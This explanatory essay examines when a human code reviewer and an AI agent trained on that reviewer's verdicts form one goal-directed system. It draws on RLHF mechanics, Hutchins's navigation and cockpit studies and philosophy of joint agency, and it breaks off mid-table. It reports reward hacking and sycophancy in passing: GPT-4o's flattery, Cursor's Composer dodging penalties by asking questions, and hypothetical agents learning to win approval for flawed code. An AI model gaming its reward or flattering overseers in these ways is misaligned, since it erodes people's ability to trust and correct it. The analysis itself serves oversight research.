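# When a human overseer and an AI should be analysed as a single goal-directed system

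## What a human overseer does and how the reward loop works

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person watch what an AI system does and correct it when it goes wrong. For example, a paid worker might compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one, or an office employee might click "allow" before an AI program deletes a file. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides oversight into steering before the AI starts, monitoring while it runs, and auditing afterwards. Here, an overseer is a person who rates, approves or corrects an AI's work to check its behaviour.

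When a human overseer's verdicts also train the AI, it is harder to treat the overseer as outside the system, as analyses of oversight usually do. The AI changes to fit the verdicts, and its outputs can change later verdicts, because people learn what good work looks like partly from the work in front of them. This cycle is called a reward loop. Anyone explaining what happens inside one must choose a unit of analysis, meaning the set of people and tools that the explanation treats as one thing.

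The same example appears in every section. A software company uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans and carries out tasks by itself, to write changes to its code. A human reviewer reads each change and approves or rejects it. Approved changes go into the product. The company also trains the agent's successor on the verdicts, and the same reviewer then reads the successor's changes.

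### From a verdict to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model knowledge, but *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on one such model, points out that pre-training leaves open how the model should behave. Developers settle that in post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of work. They first tune the model on good responses written by people or older models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

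In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are ultimately based on human judgments. Developers usually show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better, rather than asking for a number, because two people may rate the same output differently. The reviewer in the example might see two repairs of the same bug and pick one. But people are slow, and training needs many scores (Microsoft AI's standard settings call for 128 responses to each training problem). So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human choices, and use it to score the outputs.

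*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which applies the method to plans for undoing damage that an AI agent has caused, sets out the ingredients. The data are pairs of outputs, each with a label recording which one people preferred. The reward model R gives every output a single number. The standard way of fitting it turns the gap between two numbers into a predicted choice:

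P(people prefer i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(i) − R(j))))

Training adjusts R until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If R gives one repair a 2 and the other a 1, the predicted chance that the reviewer picks the first is about 73 per cent. If the scores are equal, it is 50 per cent. The formula does not include whether the code works, so working code scores highly only to the extent that the reviewer's choices favoured it.

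The last step optimises the AI against the reward model, a statistical copy of the reviewer's past choices. In Microsoft AI's version, the training system draws a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread. It then makes the responses that scored above the average more probable. No person takes part in this step, so where the reward model's scores differ from the reviewer's judgement, training follows the scores until somebody collects new comparisons.

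### What large developers train on in late 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Where a machine can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution, developers reward the model for passing the check. For open-ended work, many developers use rubrics. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses the response against each one, and the training system combines the results into one number. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with pairwise preferences, describes them as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. The drawback of rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

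The companies' own documents show this mixture. Microsoft AI typically takes its reward from running code, a prompted AI judge or a trained reward model, then adds a bonus for reasoning in English and subtracts a penalty for length. It trained separate models for science and mathematics, for coding, and for helpfulness and safety before merging them. According to its announcement, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, it also uses human preference data to check whether better benchmark results mean better experiences for users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in a written constitution and the use of crowd workers to select preferred outputs and test for safety. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for Gemini. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) emphasises reinforcement learning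 that teaches models to reason, which allows them to follow policies the company has set.

People still give verdicts, but they also write the rubrics, constitutions and tests that produce verdicts without them. In the coding example, if the successor's reward includes automatic tests, a change that breaks them scores badly on that part of the reward whatever the reviewer thought of it. The reviewer's judgement has most influence on what the tests don't cover: whether the code is readable, whether the design will last, and whether anyone needed the change. A reward loop between reviewer and agent should therefore be strongest on those points, although this is inferred from how the rewards combine, not reported by the companies.

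### Looser loops in everyday use

Much feedback now comes from users who are doing their own work. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give the commercial reasons: user feedback costs the provider nothing, tracks satisfaction and allows personalisation. A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, so developers need training methods that work on single ratings. Williams and colleagues also warn that training for reward creates an incentive to influence whoever gives the reward, which is true of every reward loop. A later section covers the evidence that this influence misleads overseers.

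OpenAI met a mild form of the problem in April 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The model began to validate users' doubts and anger. Before release, a small group of users had tried the update and liked it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and released the update, then withdrew it days later. Because users' approval was part of both the training signal and the release test, the test was poorly suited to exposing a fault in the signal.

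Approvals of code are a clearer example. The company Cursor sells a code editor whose Tab feature proposes the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates the reward with a simple version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance at more than one in four. With a more elaborate version of the reward, Cursor trained a model that made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

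The closest real case to the running example is Composer, Cursor's coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The paper treats "the person who oversees and directs its actions" as part of the agent's environment. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed this through their monitoring and changed the reward.

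Not every approval is used to train the AI. Many agents ask permission before they delete a file or use a tool, and the user's click may do nothing more than allow that action. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on the suggestions from its Copilot assistant that individual users accept or modify, unless they opt out. It excludes customers on business plans. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, training on consumer chats and coding sessions depends mainly on the user's permission, and Anthropic may also train on thumbs ratings. Two reviewers can therefore do identical work while only one of them helps train the AI, because of a setting neither has looked at.

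### Three time scales

During a conversation, the AI's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, and only the text of the conversation changes. The reviewer rejects a proposed change and says why, the AI revises it, and the revision and its explanation influence the reviewer's next decision. This exchange may take ten minutes.

Over months of use, both the assistant and the person change. Many assistants store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations, which changes their behaviour towards that person without any retraining. OpenAI found that such memory makes flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A reviewer may learn where the agent tends to make mistakes, or may stop checking. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee for this reason. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the April 2025 episode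 on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

Over rounds of training, an overseer's verdicts change the model's weights, so they can affect people who had no part in them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting happened to favour metaphors with goblins and gremlins. That setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The habit spread to responses without the setting, probably partly because developers reused the model's outputs as training examples, and it appeared in GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality. The goblins were harmless and easy to count, but a reviewer's blind spot for a certain kind of bug could spread the same way, with no telltale word to search for.

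It is safer to tell which of these is at work by what has changed (the text of the conversation, the stored memory and the person's habits, or the weights) than by how much time has passed. Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day, so a programmer may go through many training rounds in a week, while other companies retrain every few months.

### What "goal-directed" means

A goal-directed system is one that would act differently if its actions had different effects on what it pursues. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a firm and a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It blocks the water as well as any valve would, but it isn't goal-directed, because it would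 stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The policy together with its training process does adapt, so they count that combination as an agent. (A modern coding agent that reads about the change in its instructions may adjust without retraining, so the distinction is less sharp than it was in 2022.) In the running example, the training process depends on the reviewer's verdicts, so the reviewer is part of the system that adapts.

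A reviewer's influence on an AI is not enough to make the two a single agent. Customers influence a firm's prices, but they are not considered part of the firm. A further condition must hold, and a later section sets out formal tests for it.

### Two agents, one agent, or one agent with a tool

The reviewer and the coding agent can be described in three ways. The first treats them as two agents. The reviewer pursues sound code, the AI together with its training pursues approvals, and each adapts to the other, as tax inspectors and taxpayers do. The second treats them as one agent with a single goal, and an approval is a step inside that agent, like a writer's second look at a draft. The third treats them as one agent with a tool, and either of them can be the tool. Most people would give the AI that role, but Kenton and colleagues remark that people, too, can be "manipulable like tools" in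 some settings. In that case the AI and its training pursue the goal, and the reviewer is the part that supplies approvals.

The choice of analysis changes what one should expect to see. Suppose the company starts using the code for payments, and a rounding error nobody minded now costs money. If there are two agents, the reviewer starts rejecting changes with the error, so rejections jump, then fall once a successor has learned to round properly. If the AI is the reviewer's tool, the reviewer rewrites the instructions, the AI's work changes the same day, and rejections barely move. If the reviewer is the AI's tool, rejections also barely move, but because the reviewer keeps approving changes that resemble earlier approved ones, and the losses mount. If the pair is one agent, the reviewer and the AI adjust together, and replacing either disrupts the adjustment. A steady rejection rate is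 therefore compatible with both a well-run team and a reviewer who no longer checks anything.

An approval also becomes weaker evidence that a change is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of the agent's changes are sound, and that the reviewer approves 95 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the flawed ones. An approval then raises the probability that a change is sound from 90 to nearly 98 per cent. If the agent's successors learn to write flawed changes that this reviewer approves as often as sound ones, the probability stays at 90 per cent after an approval. The company would record more approvals than before and train the next successor on them.

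Whether the reviewer and the AI are described as one agent or two also affects who is responsible for the rounding error. A reviewer who is a separate agent and had a real chance to catch the error bears much of the blame. But if the reviewer had become a source of approvals inside somebody else's system, blaming them looks like what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", in which people are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. Passi and Singh would first ask whether the reviewer understood the AI's limits, could see what it had done, and had enough control to step in before the damage was done. If the two are described as one agent, we should also consider the company that paired them and decided to train the next agent on their approvals.

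## How to map the joint system by watching the work

Before deciding whether a reviewer and a coding agent are one agent, an analyst has to decide what the system contains. It might include the automatic tests, the written instructions, or the colleague who chose the model. Researchers in distributed cognition, the study of thinking as a process spread over people, instruments and records, decide this by watching people work and recording what they do. Their best-known subjects are sailors and pilots, so applying their method to a reward loop assumes that it also suits a different kind of work.

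### How a navigation team finds its position

In November 1980 the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins spent most of a week on a US Navy ship studying the crew who ran its steam engines, and he became interested in the navigators' work when he visited the bridge at the end of the trip. Hutchins writes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he returned to the subject in 1984 expecting to study how individuals think, and realised only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that several people shared the thinking. He therefore moved his unit of analysis "out beyond the skin of the individual person" and treated the whole navigation team as the thing that computes.

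The ship, which Hutchins calls the *Palau*, is a helicopter carrier passing through San Diego harbour. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how a team of up to ten people fixes the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look at landmarks through sights that show compass direction, and they read the degrees into an intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes each number in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets the angle on a special protractor and draws a line on the chart. The ship is where three such lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, while the navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the chart and advise on steering.

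The direction of one landmark starts as a view through a sight, then becomes a number, a spoken word, a log entry, a spoken word again, an angle on a protractor and finally a pencil line. No sailor follows it through every step. The sailor at the sight has to recognise a tower and read a scale but doesn't need to know where the ship is, while the plotter knows the ship's position without having seen the tower. Even the navigator, who understands every job, works mainly from the chart and the log.

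Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, recorded teams like this one on several ships and found surprisingly many mistakes. The teams caught nearly all of them, so someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected any. Seifert and Hutchins say that a person needs four things to catch a mistake: access to the mistake or some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, attention, and a perspective from which the mistake is visible. The sailor at the sight may see only three digits where the plotter sees a direction, so the plotter is the first to notice an impossible direction. The plotting method also helps the team catch mistakes. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the team always draws three, which form a small triangle if the bearings are good and a large one if any of them is wrong.

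Sailors on these ships start by taking bearings and later move up to plotting, so the people who receive the numbers once produced such numbers themselves and know what can go wrong with them. Nobody seems to have planned this overlap. A code reviewer has only part of the overlap, because they have written code but never in the way the agent writes it, and that part may shrink with time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that using agents makes them more distant from the code they have to check. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because the agent had written the code around it.

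Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculating and watches how the others do it. The captain could put this person to work on the calculations instead. That might reduce the number of errors, but it would leave fewer people free to notice them. A reviewer who reads code without writing any has a similar position, except that the reviewer's verdicts also train whoever writes the next change. (The sailors' corrections train people too, but a sailor can ask what was wrong.)

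### When the gyrocompass failed

On one entry into harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the ship's gyrocompass, the instrument that shows true north. The sailors could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, but to get a direction for the chart somebody now had to add the ship's heading. The remaining magnetic compass gives a heading that needs two corrections, one for the difference between magnetic and true north (variation) and one for the effect of the ship's own iron (deviation):

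true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Each bearing takes three additions, so a set of three takes nine. If the team first works out the ship's true heading, which takes two additions, and then adds it to each relative bearing, it needs only five. But someone has to keep the true heading and pass it on at the right moment, so the shorter method also requires a different division of labour.

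*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how a team of sailors, after a rather chaotic search, settled into a stable way of working much like one a good designer might have drawn up. Some of this came from conscious thought, but the new division of mental labour arose as individual sailors adjusted to what each saw as the demands of their own job. The team was working in the new way before any member could have described it.

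One reason to watch people as well as interview them is that a reviewer and a coding agent may have divided the work without anyone deciding to. If the agent always gets the formatting right, the reviewer may stop checking formatting, then naming, then whole files of a familiar kind. If asked what they check, the reviewer might sincerely give the list from a year ago, while a screen recording would show which files they open now.

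### How a cockpit remembers a number

An airliner has to slow down to land, and at low speeds its wings cannot hold it up unless the crew extend flaps and slats, which enlarge them. Each flap and slat setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew must have the right speeds ready when they are very busy. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how crews manage this in an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. He draws on manuals, simulator recordings and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit.

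Suppose the fuel display shows a total weight of 121,600 pounds. The pilot who isn't flying turns to the 122,000-pound card in a booklet that usually has one card for every 2,000 pounds. The card lists 227 knots for a wing with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to 128 for landing with full flaps. That pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of an airspeed dial. When the needle nears the first marker ten or fifteen minutes later, the flying pilot calls for the next setting and the other moves the lever. Neither has to remember the number 227, because both can see whether the needle has reached the marker.

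Hutchins argues that speed bugs give pilots an easier task, judging whether two things are close together, and leave their memories no better than before, although the bugs are usually described as helping pilots remember. In his view, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. He means this as a plain description of a function, since the crew create a record that lasts and guides what they do later.

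An error can get in at every change of form in this chain. Swapping two digits is probably the most common mistake when pilots copy speeds from the card. The same changes also allow checks. The card shows the weight next to the speeds, so a pilot can compare that weight with the fuel display a few inches above. The flying pilot reads the numbers back, and before landing both pilots compare their markers with each other's and with the card.

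Some of the practices Hutchins saw were not in any manual. One orange marker on the dial has a base about ten knots wide. Pilots use that width to check their speed, because if the needle points to any part of the marker, they are within five knots of the right speed. An engineer who had written the specifications for such a dial told Hutchins that they didn't state the width of the base.

### Where the system ends

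Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people control complex machinery, use the related term "joint cognitive system" for people and machines that do a task together. They identify such a system by what it achieves, which is to keep some process under control by adjusting to events. They count something as part of the system if it matters to the task and the system can control it. Wind matters when landing a plane, but the crew cannot control it, so it counts as part of the environment.

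The system's boundary depends on whose task the analyst is studying. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had probably chosen the model too. The choice of model is part of the environment in an analysis of that developer's work, but part of the system in an analysis of the company, because the company can change it. An analyst therefore has to state the question before drawing the boundary, and two analysts with different questions can both be right to draw different boundaries.

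*How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* accepts that studying the joint system was an advance on studying pilots one at a time, but argues that Hutchins's account still doesn't adequately describe the cockpit. It proposes a "kinetic" description. The objection partly holds for his paper on the MD-80, which gives what he calls a stylised account of a normal approach. In a reward loop, where each round of training changes one of the parties, a single map goes out of date quickly.

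Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed *Cognition in the Wild* in the same symposium, thought Hutchins had ended his analysis too early. Hutchins wrote as if sailors compared a chart with the outside world, but engineers and mapmakers put some of the landmarks at the harbour mouth there for navigators to find, so the outside world is partly a product of the same organisation. The same problem can arise in software when a reviewer compares a change with its test results. Several of the developers in the interviews treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, but agents now write many of the tests. When the same agent has written both the code and its test, the reviewer is comparing two of the agent's outputs with each other.

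### Four steps for the code reviewer

Based on these studies, an analyst can follow one piece of information from the AI's output to the verdict and back into the AI, recording each change in its form and who can alter it at each point. The analyst can then look at what happens when something breaks.

Suppose the agent has rewritten the function that adds up an invoice so that it rounds each line to the nearest penny before adding. Three items at 33.4 pence then come to 99 pence instead of the correct 100. An observer who followed this change through the company might draw up a table like this one.

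| Where the information is | Its form | Who or what can alter it | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's change | Lines of code and a written summary | The agent, the instruction file, the team that picks the model | Alternatives the agent discarded |
| The test run | Pass or fail | Whoever wrote the tests, possibly the agent | Anything without a test, such as fractions of a penny |
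| The review screen | Changed lines in colour | The maker of the review tool | Other code that uses the function |
| The reviewer's judgement | An opinion, perhaps a comment | The reviewer, the agent's summary, a deadline | Lines the reviewer skims |
| The verdict | Approve or reject | The reviewer | The reasons |
| The training data | One label for each change | Staff who select and filter the data | The comment, unless somebody keeps it |
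| The successor | New weights | The training process | Any trace of this particular verdict |

It is best to follow a real code change. A company's written policy may say that a human reviews all code, but that doesn't show whether the reviewer reads every line or clicks through forty changes in a morning. Dhanorkar and colleagues found both attitudes. One developer approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The analyst should therefore repeat the exercise for several kinds of work.

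The interviews also show that a map must start before the developer reviews the output, because developers influence it before there is anything to approve. They write standing instructions for the agent, draft plans with it, split large jobs into small ones, and sometimes write the hardest piece of code themselves. Few of them watch the agent while it runs. Afterwards, many judge the work partly by the agent's own plan, assuming it did what it had planned. In the table, such a reviewer's opinion depends on the agent in two ways, through the code and through the agent's account of the code. These are developers' own reports, mostly from one company and all from July and August 2025, so they are better evidence of which links to look for than of how often each occurs.

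Information changes form most at the verdict. The reviewer in the earlier illustration approved nearly all the sound code changes and a fifth of the flawed ones. That reviewer's verdicts carry on average about 0.54 bits of information each, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Only about 0.21 bits concern whether the code is sound. The rest comes from the reviewer giving different verdicts on changes of the same quality. A comment such as "add first, then round" contains much more information and tells the agent what to do. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that busy sailors sometimes reduced a correction to a complaint, which may be of little use to the person who made the mistake. The company can train the agent on a very large number of bare verdicts, but it loses the reviewer's reasons unless it also stores the comments and trains on them.

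The third step, recording who can alter the information, often turns up people who don't think of themselves as part of oversight. For example, one person decides which verdicts to leave out of the training data, and another designed the review screen, which may show the agent's summary above or below the code. The analyst can ask whether a different choice by each person would have changed the verdict or what the AI learned from it. If so, that person belongs in an explanation of the loop, even if they have never met the reviewer.

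Breakdowns happen often enough in a software company that an observer can wait for one, such as the reviewer going on leave, the test server failing, or a new model arriving. Suppose the tests are down for a day and the approval rate stays the same. The reviewer may never have paid attention to the tests, or may have made up for their loss by reading more carefully. The time spent on each change would help show which. If a stand-in reviewer rejects many changes of a kind that the regular reviewer always approved, the two apply different standards, and it is worth finding out whether the regular reviewer got theirs from the company or from the agent's work.

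Hutchins could see most of what he needed on a ship because the cards, dials and charts were in plain view. A reward loop is harder to observe because two of its most important steps are hidden, one in the reviewer's head and one in the model's weights. The agent's own explanations are a poor substitute for observing these steps. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, so logs of what the agent did are safer evidence.

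### Scientists checking agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh have done fieldwork closer to this case. In the computational biology laboratory they studied, biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory tasks. The scientists set a task, run it under fixed conditions, and examine the results and logs afterwards, without watching the agents run. Passi and Singh joined the scientists' conversations and took notes; the notes they cite date from October to December 2025. They also interviewed people who build and use agents elsewhere.

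In one task the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's numbers fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed. But the team checked its method and found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

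Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The work passes between files and sometimes between programming languages, and Python counts from zero while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that overlooks this shifts every label by one video frame, yet the program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. Ryo, the lead researcher (the name is a pseudonym), used simple graphs to guard against such errors. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs should move in opposite phase, so a graph in which they don't shows that something has already gone wrong. Both errors arose where information changed form, as the copying errors in the cockpit do, and neither was obvious from the finished result.

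The team also argued about how much of the method to put into the agent's instructions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that very detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only assemble what the scientists had already worked out. With sparse instructions the agent did slightly worse, but its own assumptions were easier to see. This matters for where to draw the boundary between overseer and AI, because a scientist who writes the method into the prompt and later approves the result is partly approving their own work, which makes the approval weaker evidence about the agent.

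From their fieldwork and earlier research, Passi and Singh propose that effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge: the overseer understands what the system can do, how it fails and what it is meant for.
- Observation: the overseer can see the intermediate steps and assumptions as well as the result.
- Control: the overseer can limit the system's tools and data, or require it to ask before it acts.
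- Intervention: the overseer can step in and correct a fault in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh have observed, builders give most attention to intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user could inspect every step, but few people would read that much to check one answer.

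An analyst can use the table to check which components the code reviewer has at each stage. A reviewer who can reject a change but cannot see what the tests covered has intervention without observation. Attention and perspective, which Seifert and Hutchins found on ships, are worth adding to the table, since a reviewer may have every log available but no time to open one. The scientists in the laboratory had both because examining agents was their job. Passi and Singh do not report that the scientists' verdicts were used to train the agents, so their cases show how an overseer finds faults but not what happens when the AI adapts to the overseer.

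### Paid raters

Many of the human judgements used in training come from paid raters who have no use for the answers they compare. For them, the table needs at least two more rows: the guidelines on what to prefer, and any score their employer uses to judge their work. Suppose the employer scores raters on how often they agree with colleagues. A rater thinks answer A is better but expects 70 per cent of the others to choose B. Choosing B then gives the rater a 70 per cent chance of matching any one colleague, compared with 30 per cent for the honest choice. The rater has a reason to report a guess about other people's opinions, and the reward model would be trained on that guess as if it were a judgement of quality.

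An observer can check whether raters are trying to match the guidelines and scoring rule by noting when they reread the guidelines, when they ask each other what "the right answer" is, and whether their choices change after a poor score. If their choices do change, whoever wrote the guidelines and the scoring rule is influencing the verdicts, and an analysis of only the rater and the AI is too narrow.

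### A system that computes need not have a goal

Fieldwork of this kind can establish that a task belongs to the whole group, but not that the group is an agent. Suppose somebody put the speed booklet for a different aircraft in the MD-80. The crew would look up the wrong speeds, read them out, set the markers and compare them with the card, and everything would match. A pilot might notice that the numbers looked odd for an aircraft of that weight. But the arrangement of cards and markers would keep supplying the same speeds even if they were dangerous, so by the definition used here it isn't goal-directed, although the pilots are.

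The navigation team is a harder case because it found a new way to produce positions when its instrument failed, which looks like goal-directed behaviour. But this could equally come from several people who each wanted to do their own job and bring the ship in safely. Bazerman, in the review symposium, asks where the sailors' commitment to such narrow tasks comes from. He doubts that military discipline fully explains it, since teams on merchant ships and yachts navigate in much the same way. Hutchins says that the people in his system "cannot be described entirely in computational terms".

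A reviewer and a coding agent cannot rely on a common purpose of that sort. The table for the invoice change would be the same whether training had pushed the agent towards correct totals or towards whatever this reviewer approves. It would also be the same whether the reviewer cared about the totals or about clearing the queue. To learn what the pair pursues, somebody would have to change the consequences of an approval and see which parts of the system adjust. An observer who only watches has to wait for those consequences to change by accident.

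## What makes two parties one agent

Before running such a test, an analyst has to decide what counts as one agent. Philosophers have proposed several standards and disagree about which is right. Most of them had in mind people painting a house together, or courts and companies, so applying their standards to an overseer and an AI goes further than they did.

The same behaviour can be joint or separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example from John Searle in which several people run to a shelter. They might each be getting out of the rain, or they might be performing a piece that has them all run there. Searle located the difference in the performers' minds, in an intention of the form "we are doing this". Later accounts explain it by how the parties' plans connect, what they owe each other, or whether the group has a view of its own.

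### Plans that interlock

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts with strangers on a crowded pavement. They watch each other and adjust their steps to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together. What is missing, he thinks, is a certain connection between their intentions. An intention is part of a plan: someone who intends to visit a sister in Boston next month has a reason to buy a ticket there and has ruled out a ticket to Paris for the same dates. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston if five things hold:

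- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out bundling the other person into the boot of a car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way.
- Each will keep the intention as long as the other does, and otherwise drop it.
- Each can find all this out about the other.

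Bratman's account is attractive because it explains cooperation using only the planning that people already do for themselves, without a group mind. If one traveller intends that they both get to Boston and knows that the other cannot manage the luggage alone, ordinary consistency gives the first a reason to help. The travellers can also have different reasons for going. So a reviewer who cares about customers and an agent shaped by training to win approvals could in principle share an intention to produce sound code, provided that both intended it.

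*Intentional joint agency* (2013) objects that conditions like these demand too much, because young children seem to cooperate on purpose long before they can think about other people's intentions in the way such accounts require. Bratman can reply that the complicated parts may be implicit in how people are disposed to respond, and that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary for acting together. That answers the point about children but makes the account less useful for ruling out joint action, since a reviewer and an agent that fail the conditions might still be acting together in some other way.

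### A commitment neither side can cancel alone

Margaret Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, thinks that what people owe each other belongs in the definition of acting together. If José stops while he and Marta are walking to the bank together, Marta, unlike a bystander, is entitled to rebuke him or demand that he keep going. If he announces that he is going home, Marta may well feel that he should have asked her first.

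Gilbert explains acting together in terms of a joint commitment. Two people form one by openly expressing their readiness for it, so that each knows the other has done so. They then have a collective goal, meaning they are committed to acting, as far as they can, like a single person with that goal. Neither can cancel the commitment alone unless they agreed otherwise at the start. For example, two acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue may both understand that either can stop at any time. People act together when each is guided by their joint commitment and acts to fulfil it.

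Her best argument is that this one idea explains why José owes Marta an explanation, why he needs her agreement to leave, and why "we are going to the bank" gives him a reason to walk even if he no longer wants to go. The obligations need not be moral. People who do something wrong together can owe each other their parts in it, even though morally they ought to stop.

In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman objects that Gilbert has built the obligations into the thing they are supposed to follow from. Suppose Marta and José are walking to the bank, but she secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway there and he secretly plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that they still have the collective goal of getting there, though neither intends to. Their plans explain why the walk will break down, but they don't explain coordination. Similarly, a software company's written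 policy may commit the reviewer to sound code and give the company grounds for complaint if the reviewer approves changes without checking them, but it doesn't let anyone predict which changes the reviewer will approve.

### Acting as a member

Raimo Tuomela distinguishes acting in the "I-mode", as a private person who may still share a goal with others, from acting in the "we-mode", as a member of a group. His *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* defends three criteria for the we-mode. Members act for a group reason, such as the group's decision to paint its clubhouse. They satisfy a collectivity condition, which means roughly that they succeed or fail together. They also have a collective commitment, which a member normally needs the group's permission to leave.

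Tuomela's most useful argument for the overseer's case is that people facing the same gains and losses can act differently depending on which of the two modes they reason in. Suppose two reviewers look after the same code and, to use invented figures, reading carefully takes a reviewer three hours a week and saves each of the two reviewers two hours of repairs. A reviewer who asks "what should I do?" finds that careful reading takes three hours and saves them only two, whatever the other does, and so skims. If both ask "what should we do?", they find that when both read carefully, each spends three hours and saves four, and so both read carefully.

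A critic can say that the careful reviewers are just private persons who care about their team. *Joint actions we mode and i mode* argues that Tuomela has no satisfactory way to distinguish the we-mode from this "pro-group I-mode", and that the simpler individual account should therefore be preferred. Tuomela replies that a group's reason need not match any member's private reasons, and that a group can keep its goals while its members change. But in his *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper*, he holds that a group agent is partly fictitious, though it has real effects through its members. Its beliefs and wants are fictitious because the members attribute them to it, much as actors take on roles. The only minds involved are the members' own, and he describes their capacity for thought as biological.

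### Groups with views of their own

Christian List and Philip Pettit set a different kind of standard, which applies to the group itself. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent of any kind must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on the two together. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get some meets all three conditions, and a company can meet them too. The argument for taking this literally is that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that we have provisional reason to accept an assumption that good explanations require. Cooperation alone isn't enough for group agency. List holds that when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

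A group's view can't always be a summary of its members' views. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows this with a puzzle from the law. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the builder is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the builder break it? | Is the builder liable? |
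|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
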